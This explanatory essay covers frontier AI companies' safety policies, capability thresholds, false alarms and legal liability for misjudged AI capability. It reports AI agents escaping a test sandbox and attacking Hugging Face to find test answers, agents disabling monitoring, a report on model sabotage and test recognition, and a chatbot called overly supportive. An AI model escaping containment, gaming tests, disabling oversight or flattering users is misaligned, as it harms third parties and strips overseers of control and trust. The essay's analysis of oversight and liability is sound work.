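METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve AI companies that have published rules for what they will do if one of their models turns out to be dangerous. Most of them follow the same steps. The company works out how a model could help cause a catastrophe, decides how capable the model would have to be, tests for signs of that capability, and adds safeguards if the model comes too close to that level.

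### From a threat to a safeguard

A company starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the one behind its rules on CBRN weapons. This threat model covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use such a weapon. After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that AI would mostly help these people over long projects with many conversations. Its safeguards therefore don't aim to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

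A company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a threat becomes serious. Anthropic's is "the ability to significantly assist" people in obtaining, producing or deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The definition gives no figure for how much help is significant. To judge whether a model has reached the threshold, the company relies on warning tests. Anthropic's include tasks that stand in for part of the work, such as acquiring a virus, and sessions in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

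A warning test also needs a safety margin, because models and the tools around them improve between rounds of testing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) pairs its dangerous levels, called "Critical Capability Levels", with "alert thresholds". A model should trigger an alert if it might reach the critical level before Google next assesses it.

How far an alert threshold should sit below the level considered dangerous depends on how fast models improve. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. At that rate of progress, a developer that considered a model dangerous at 90% on such a test and tested every three months would need an alert threshold of about 41%. If it tested every month, it could set the threshold at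 about 74% and would investigate fewer harmless models. But Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six because the shorter interval pushed its teams to run tests often instead of running them well.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a fixed buffer equivalent to a sixfold scale-up of the model. In its online log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as giving the model several tries and keeping the best. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be low. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because nobody could predict with confidence how large the buffer should be.

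Google adds that tests for misuse need to be conservative, because attackers may put much more effort than testers into getting dangerous answers out of a model. It doesn't expect anyone to work harder than its own staff at using its models for AI research, so in that area it may rely partly on how much the models already help them.

### Who has to prove what

When Anthropic dropped the fixed margin, it also stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance. It had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold, or else add the stronger safeguards. This rule-out standard changes the outcome only when the evidence is unclear, because a company that waits for proof of danger would then release the model with ordinary protections.

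In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It had not determined that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold, but it could not rule this out. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold not to need these safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers told the company that it performed in a qualitatively different way from anything they had tried before. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4, had improved less and kept the ordinary protections.

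The main ASL-3 safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous biological material. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around them. It uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are a very large file, copying them out would take a long time, which gives staff more chance to notice.

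Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them. It also said that adding them would let its engineers practise before they had to rely on the protections, which would be useful even if the model was harmless. Like building classifiers early, this makes a false alarm less wasteful.

In the same month, however, Anthropic made the standard easier to meet. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the people ASL-3 security has to stop. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights and that attackers were more likely to get at the model by tricking it through the normal product. That reasoning may be correct, but the change shows how a company that writes its own standard can reduce what it has to do without changing the threshold.

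### The zone of ambiguity

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, and its announcement said that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that any given model was low-risk, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The laboratory trial of novices, which Anthropic had supported, did not settle the question either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity".

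A rule-out standard still requires a company to keep safeguards on when it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. But if that is true of every new model, the standard no longer distinguishes the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones. Safety then depends on how well the safeguards work, which a test of the model's biology knowledge can't measure.

Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it reports that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A company can reasonably protect its own model because of a 10% chance of danger, but that is much less likely to persuade a rival to take the same precautions.

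The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research caused similar trouble. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, as it would have done if the model had crossed the threshold.

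### From a promise to an argument

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has two lists instead. The first contains measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, including keeping its biology safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. The second contains measures that every frontier developer should take, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

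Under the second list, a developer whose model reaches a threshold should make a "strong argument" that the model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The developer still has the burden of proof, but failing to meet it no longer automatically means stopping. Anthropic promises to delay its models in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs.

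Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. Its case on sabotage rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive aims of their own that nobody has detected. It also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a fairly good argument against one company pausing development alone, but a weaker one against safeguards on a company's own product, because a filter on one model reduces the help an attacker can get unless a rival offers an equally capable model without one. Anthropic kept its biology filters, so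 the new policy mostly loosens its commitments for more capable models, where the old safeguards would have been hardest to achieve.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of its pledge to pause would have a fair complaint, even if the new policy is more realistic.

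### When 1.97 is close to two

Version 3.4 also has a numerical threshold. Anthropic considers AI research to be dramatically accelerating if it observes or expects AI to improve at twice the rate it would without much help from AI, and if automation plausibly explains much of the difference. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together make a ninefold scale-up. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold scale-up. (Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily have this effect, because doubling the work that goes into research doesn't always double the rate of progress.)

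*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic estimated the acceleration in AI progress to be less than twofold. METR reviewed an unredacted version of the report and calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. It is hard to believe that anyone can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%, so an estimate of 1.97 would not have been enough if Anthropic had needed to prove that it was clearly below two.

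On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. These statements are compatible because only the first is about a single model.

Counting expected progress provides a safety margin because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously identified an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't fully check the forecasts, because Anthropic has kept some of them confidential. The company's plans for when the threshold is met include logging all critical AI development work, ambitious security research and an outside review of its risk reports, but no automatic pause.

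Some sceptics reject the threat model itself. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research, which disputes that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful, autonomous AI. If the group is right, Anthropic could have measured the acceleration perfectly and still raised a false alarm, because its account of how the harm would happen would be wrong.

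### The rules at OpenAI and Google

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities, and rates models as High or Critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by a site that monitors AI companies, gives the wording of the High thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever was available the year before, every step might look small while the total help grew large. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic similarly compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

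In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it automates full attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important flaws. The commentary objects that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates anything.

OpenAI has treated uncertain cases much as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Axios reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI rated models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High, then announced in 2026 that, based on tests and expert assessments of newer capabilities, it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities".

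By default, Google considers the risk acceptable if its assessment indicates that a model has not reached one of its critical capability levels. Taken alone, this rule would put the burden of proof on showing that a model is dangerous. The alert thresholds shift some of that burden back, because an alert obliges Google to investigate and draw up a response. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added a lower set of "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but less severe.

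If Google decides after an alert that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the first threshold was badly placed. But it also lets the people who must respond to an alert change what triggers one, so Google ought to publish the old and new thresholds and its reasons for any change.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
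|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| If the evidence is unclear | Keeps its biology safeguards; elsewhere, publishes its reasoning | Has planned for the higher rating in cybersecurity | Investigates when a model reaches an alert threshold |
| How competitors matter | Promises delay only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are all safer | Can judge its safeguards against rivals' practice | Counts less added risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards |

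### Grading the written rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve companies' rules on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was how well a company justifies its elicitation, particularly whether it shows that its testers try as hard as a real attacker would. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several elicitation methods in expert detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% because they recognised the need to match realistic attackers but gave no numbers. Five companies scored zero.

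If a company scored zero, a reassuring test result could mean that the model is safe or that nobody tried very hard, and outsiders can't tell which from its published rules. However, the scores cover written commitments and not practice, so OpenAI's 90% is a good mark only for its document. Practice can differ from what a company has written, and Anthropic's log shows that its tests left out basic techniques in the first year of its policy.

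Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company could have scored 54% by adopting the best practices already found among the twelve. The grades depend on judgment, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper that shares an author with this one. The study also graded an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced with version 3.0.

Stelling and colleagues found that companies' rules were weakest on safeguards, where the zone of ambiguity makes them most important. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a filter. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards would have to provide.

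### Limits on risk instead of capability

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a risk threshold might allow no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model leads to an attack killing 1,000 people.

Suppose ten people a year would try such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model and 1 in 2,000 with it. The model adds

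10 × (1/2,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.0049,

or about a 0.5% chance of an attack per year, which is 49 times the limit. The safeguards would have to stop about 98% of these people from getting the model's help. If the model raised each person's chance only to 1 in 50,000, it would add exactly 1 in 10,000 and need no safeguards. A risk threshold can therefore tell a company where to put its capability threshold and how good its safeguards need to be.

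The weakness of this calculation is that its inputs are uncertain. Nobody knows how many people would try each year, and if it were 100 instead of ten, the safeguards would have to stop 99.8% of them. But a company that chooses a capability threshold without any figures is also guessing, and it gives outsiders less to dispute.

None of the twelve companies defines the risk it will tolerate by combining severity with probability. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars. These thresholds describe only severity. A draft proposal for Congress, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), also omits probability. It would block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than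 50 deaths or serious injuries. Almost any capable model has some tiny probability of causing that much harm, so the rule's effect depends on how likely the harm has to be.

The risk management that Stelling and colleagues take from older industries begins with how much risk is acceptable, and the operator then has to show that it stays below that level. AI companies mostly begin with what the model can do and settle how much risk is acceptable only implicitly, when they choose their safeguards, so a later weakening is hard for outsiders to see. This is the strongest argument for the view that capability thresholds have displaced established safety standards. But older industries learned a lot from past accidents, and AI companies can't wait for a catastrophe to calibrate their estimates. Capability tests at least measure something that exists now. The two methods work best together, with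 a risk limit to justify the threshold and tests to check whether a model has reached it.

### What false alarms cost

False alarms harm legitimate users first. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from someone planning an attack, and a filter wrongly blocks one harmless question in a thousand. The filter would block about 1,000 harmless questions a day, so even if it caught all ten dangerous ones, 99% of the questions it blocked would be harmless. Anthropic accepts that such mistakes are inevitable, but it reduced them substantially before launch and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic.

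Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain filters. To qualify, an organisation needs an established relationship with the company, basic security and a record of following its rules. A large university may meet these requirements easily, but a student or a new company may not. Security researchers, such as those who found the PHP flaws, face the same problem.

Delayed releases have a cost too, though like other missed benefits it leaves almost no record.

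False alarms can also make later warnings less believable. Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. If the models it protects have a 20% chance on average, four in five of its alarms will be false even if its estimates are accurate. People who don't know this will reasonably start to ignore its warnings. Saying "we cannot rule it out" makes the problem worse, because the phrase fits a 5% chance as well as a 60% one. Companies could protect their credibility by publishing a rough probability.

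When a company says its model is dangerous, it also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. Anthropic's announcement that AI was accelerating its research appeared in a prospectus, a document for people deciding whether to buy shares. A prospectus is a poor source of disinterested warnings, although it also has to describe risks. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which would be odd if the company were trying to boast.

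Some safety advocates think the danger from misuse is modest when a company runs the model on its own computers. The AI Lab Watch commentary argues that small-scale misuse would probably come first and that the company could then withdraw the model. If so, failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold does less harm, and the company can more safely wait for more evidence. This argument is less persuasive for biological weapons, because the first misuse that anyone notices might be a large one.

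### The November pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down and announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and on making the model behave as intended. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

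Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. He presented Anthropic's steps as voluntary, and its policy already allowed it to pause when the rules didn't require it. The pause on releases suits the zone of ambiguity well because it depends on how good the safeguards are, not on another attempt to prove how dangerous the model is. The pause would be easier to judge if Anthropic said how good the filters have to become.

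*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day. This is weak evidence that caution is good publicity, since the shares had been trading for only eleven days and the pause could still reduce the company's sales. Earlier in the month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had already declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

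Rumours circulated that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption, and some experts dismissed parts of them as overblown. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptographic weaknesses. The experts may have been right about the wilder versions, but the rumours had some basis.

Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants legislators, among other things, to block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. This is close to the promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in February 2026 because its competitors might not do the same. A law would remove that excuse, but legislators would then have to decide how to prove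 that a model has crossed a threshold.

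## Who pays in law when capability is misjudged

Amodei's proposed law would apply before a model did any harm. Courts mostly act afterwards, when a judge has to decide how capable the defendant should have thought the system was. An honest mistake about capability can excuse the defendant, or it can be what the defendant did wrong.

### The negligence formula

People are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would have. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the burden of doing so (B), the probability that the barge would break away (P) and the loss if it did (L). The owner was at fault if

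B < P × L.

Here B is the cost of the precaution, whereas in the earlier formula for safeguards it was the cost of a miss. P × L should include only the harm that the precaution would have prevented. Courts seldom calculate these figures, and judges normally tell juries only to consider what a reasonable person would do, but the formula shows where an estimate of capability affects the verdict.

Suppose a hospital lets a chatbot advise 10,000 patients a year. A nurse could check every answer for $60,000 a year and would catch three-quarters of the dangerous mistakes, each of which does $80,000 of harm on average. The vendor estimates from its tests that the chatbot makes one dangerous mistake per 20,000 patients. At that rate, checking would prevent $30,000 of harm a year, so the hospital could reasonably skip it. But real patients leave out symptoms, as they did in the Oxford trial, and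 the true rate turns out to be one in 2,000. Checking would have prevented $300,000 of harm a year, five times its cost.

Courts consider the risk that a reasonable hospital would have seen at the time, so a high true rate doesn't automatically make the hospital negligent. If the vendor's figure came from exam questions, and published trials had already shown that exam scores don't predict how patients fare, a reasonable hospital would have doubted the figure. If the vendor had hidden bad results from a trial with real patients, the hospital would have a good defence and the vendor a poor one.

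Suppose a developer plans to run thousands of AI agents through a hacking test. Sealing the test off from the internet would cost $2 million, and a break-out would do $200 million of damage. Quick tests suggest a 0.1% chance of a break-out, or $200,000 of expected damage, so the developer doesn't pay for the seal. If the agents are much better hackers than the quick tests suggested, the chance is 5% and the expected damage is $10 million.

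A better test is also a precaution. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agents are that good, and a thorough test costing $300,000 would settle the question. Without the test, the average chance of a break-out is 0.59%, so the expected damage is $1.18 million, less than the $2 million cost of the seal. With the test, the developer has a 10% chance of learning that it should spend $2 million on the seal to prevent $10 million of expected damage. The test is therefore worth 10% of $8 million, or $800,000, which is more than it costs. A developer that skipped it would be negligent by Hand's formula, even though its decision not to buy the seal was reasonable given what it knew.

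Underestimating a helpful system seldom leads to a lawsuit, because patients rarely learn that it would have helped them, but the law does allow for one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held a tug company partly responsible for barges lost in a storm, because radios on the tugs would have picked up the forecast. Most tug companies didn't supply radios then, but Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A patient's lawyer could make the same argument against a hospital that refused AI-supported mammography. The lawyer would also have to prove that the AI would have found this patient's cancer, and the Swedish trial shows only that it finds more cancers on average.

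### Claims that were too high

Professionals who rely on AI usually remain responsible for the result, and judges have fined lawyers over citations invented by AI under rules that long predate language models. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises lawyers to decide how much checking is needed based on the tool and the task. A lawyer can follow this advice only if she knows roughly how often the tool is wrong.

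A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers from lawsuits over errors that arise when a licensed professional uses their product. PYMNTS, a financial news site, reports that developers would get this immunity only if they published the product's main design specifications and a model card, a document describing a model and its limits. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the bill still allows claims of fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The publication condition is sensible, since doctors can't allow for weaknesses they haven't been told about. But the bill relies on professionals who know a tool's limits to catch its mistakes, and in the trials of radiologists and dermatologists many did not.

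Advertising regulators can act before a customer is injured. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check it. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. The final order, from early 2025, required it to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

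American advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. Under this rule, one of the few that penalize ignorance from the start, a company that advertises an ability it never tested breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

In discrimination law, a tool's capability matters mainly as a defence. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WFTV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He doesn't have to show that anyone exaggerated what the software could do. In a race or sex case, an employer whose selection method puts one group at a disadvantage can try to show that the method is job-related and necessary for the business. In an age case, it can point to a reasonable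 factor other than age. A tool that picked good staff no better than chance would be hard to defend on either ground.

*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June that a federal judge had refused to dismiss claims against Workday. No court has decided whether its hiring tools discriminated. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, a small site that read the filings, reports that on 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Workday also opposed nationwide classes that it says could include millions of applicants. The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027.

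Workday says that employers make the decisions and choose which AI features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence because it doesn't use rejection rates, and most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data doesn't include it. Without ages, nobody can calculate whether older applicants did worse, which makes it harder to either sue or clear a vendor that never collects them.

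### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make some of these cases easier for injured people from next week. It replaces a 1985 law on defective products and applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. It originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December", which left out products first sold on that day, and the old law covers only those marketed before it. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap, but the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still has the uncorrected date. Member states have until 9 December to put the rules into national law.

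A manufacturer is liable under the directive if a defect in its product caused harm, even if it took every care. "Product" now explicitly includes software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A firm that sells another company's model under its own name counts as a manufacturer, and it can't use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person.

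The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. A rejected job applicant would get nothing under the directive. Nor would a company such as Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim.

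A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect, and the court must consider how the seller presented it. A vendor that calls its chatbot a replacement for a doctor must therefore meet a higher standard than one that sells the same chatbot as a writing aid. An older product, such as a hospital's chatbot, does not become defective merely because a developer releases a better one.

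The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the rules on evidence help her. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for example because the technology is complex. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

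Suppose a patient claims that a chatbot told her to stay at home with a brain bleed. Under the old law, she would have needed an expert to explain why the model gave that answer. Under the new law, she can ask for the vendor's test results on headaches. If they don't settle the matter and the model is too complex for an outsider to analyse, she may need to show only that the advice was probably defective and probably made her injury worse.

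A company can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The directive refers to the "objective state" of that knowledge, so a developer can't use its own failure to look for the defect as a defence. Member states may remove this defence for some categories of product if the public interest justifies it.

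The directive leaves a gap when a model causes harm before release. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a laboratory test probably counts as neither. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, partly because of harm that AI agents recently caused during testing. Lawmakers are split, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), which quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

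### Dangers the developer should have seen

American courts have long held that manufacturers can't use their own failure to test as an excuse. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case brought by an insulation worker who had breathed asbestos for decades, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. It also said they have a duty to test, and that the amount of research "must be commensurate with the dangers involved". Hand's formula gives a similar result for the hacking test. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product, so this duty may not apply to AI developers in the same form.

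California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is the largest case so far on what a developer should have foreseen. According to the complaint, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days in July. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw and, according to OpenAI, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices.

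The rest of the case is also only alleged so far. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. How far this supports the claim about foreseeability depends on how many of the incidents happened before July and how serious they were.

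OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also says the July incident did not affect its customers' data or its services.

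Pusateri's point about other labs helps OpenAI because, if every lab has the problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless. But a danger that the whole industry has identified is easier to call foreseeable, and under *The T.J. Hooper* common practice isn't a complete defence.

California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If each misleading statement that reached a member of the public counted, the penalties could be very large. In an earlier case over pelvic mesh implants, California won about $300 million from Johnson & Johnson by counting individual deceptive communications.

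Other states have sued OpenAI over ordinary use of ChatGPT. Florida sued first, in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Its claims include deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Eight more states sued in October. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), reports allegations that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

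If the allegations in these suits are true, parents overestimated how safe ChatGPT was for their children, and OpenAI either underestimated the harm the chatbot could do or knew about it.

### What developers must assess and publish

Some newer laws require developers to look for dangers before anyone is hurt.

| Rule | What the developer must assess | What it must publish or report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
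| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, using thresholds it sets itself, including risk from its own internal use | Its safety framework, a report with each new model, and critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks, with elicitation that matches realistic attackers | A full report to the EU's AI Office and, where necessary, public summaries | A voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act |
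| SAFE AI Act | Risks under government safety standards, with government evaluators inside the company | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Draft in the US Congress |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its most extensive duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Unlike most of the companies' own thresholds, this definition includes at least a loose requirement about probability. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can collect them, so a victim gains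 little directly.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but doesn't set a standard that their tests must meet. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. New York's RAISE Act originally went further. Legislators voted to ban the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have applied something like Hand's test before release. The governor then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

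The EU Code is the most specific about underestimates. It covers CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign it agree to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they worry about could, and to add a safety margin for weak elicitation and later improvements to the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each developer must also decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors those people, and who provides assurance. This should make it harder for a company that skipped a test to claim that nobody was responsible for running it.

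The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan proposal from three members of the House of Representatives. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. As they describe it, this clause would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, since nobody told the agents to attack, but would not obviously cover a user who deliberately got a model's help with a weapon. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

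### How liability shapes testing

A company that advertises an ability invites people to rely on it, and the DoNotPay order and the EU's test for defects both make advertising it legally riskier. The incentives are worse for dangerous abilities, because a company that writes down a hazard creates evidence that it could foresee the harm. Florida's complaint refers to OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". California's attorney general cited OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to publish such problems.

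A developer can save money by skipping the hacking test if victims recover too little of their losses. A thorough test costs $300,000 and has a 10% chance of finding that the agents are dangerous, in which case the developer buys a $2 million seal. Testing therefore costs $500,000 on average. Without the seal, dangerous agents have a 5% chance of breaking out and causing $200 million of damage, so testing prevents $1 million of damage on average. If victims always recovered their full losses, testing would save the developer $500,000 overall. If they recovered only 40%, because lawsuits are expensive and it is hard to prove what an unperformed test would have found, testing would save the developer $400,000 in damages but leave it $100,000 worse off overall. Testing saves the developer money only if victims recover more than half of their losses.

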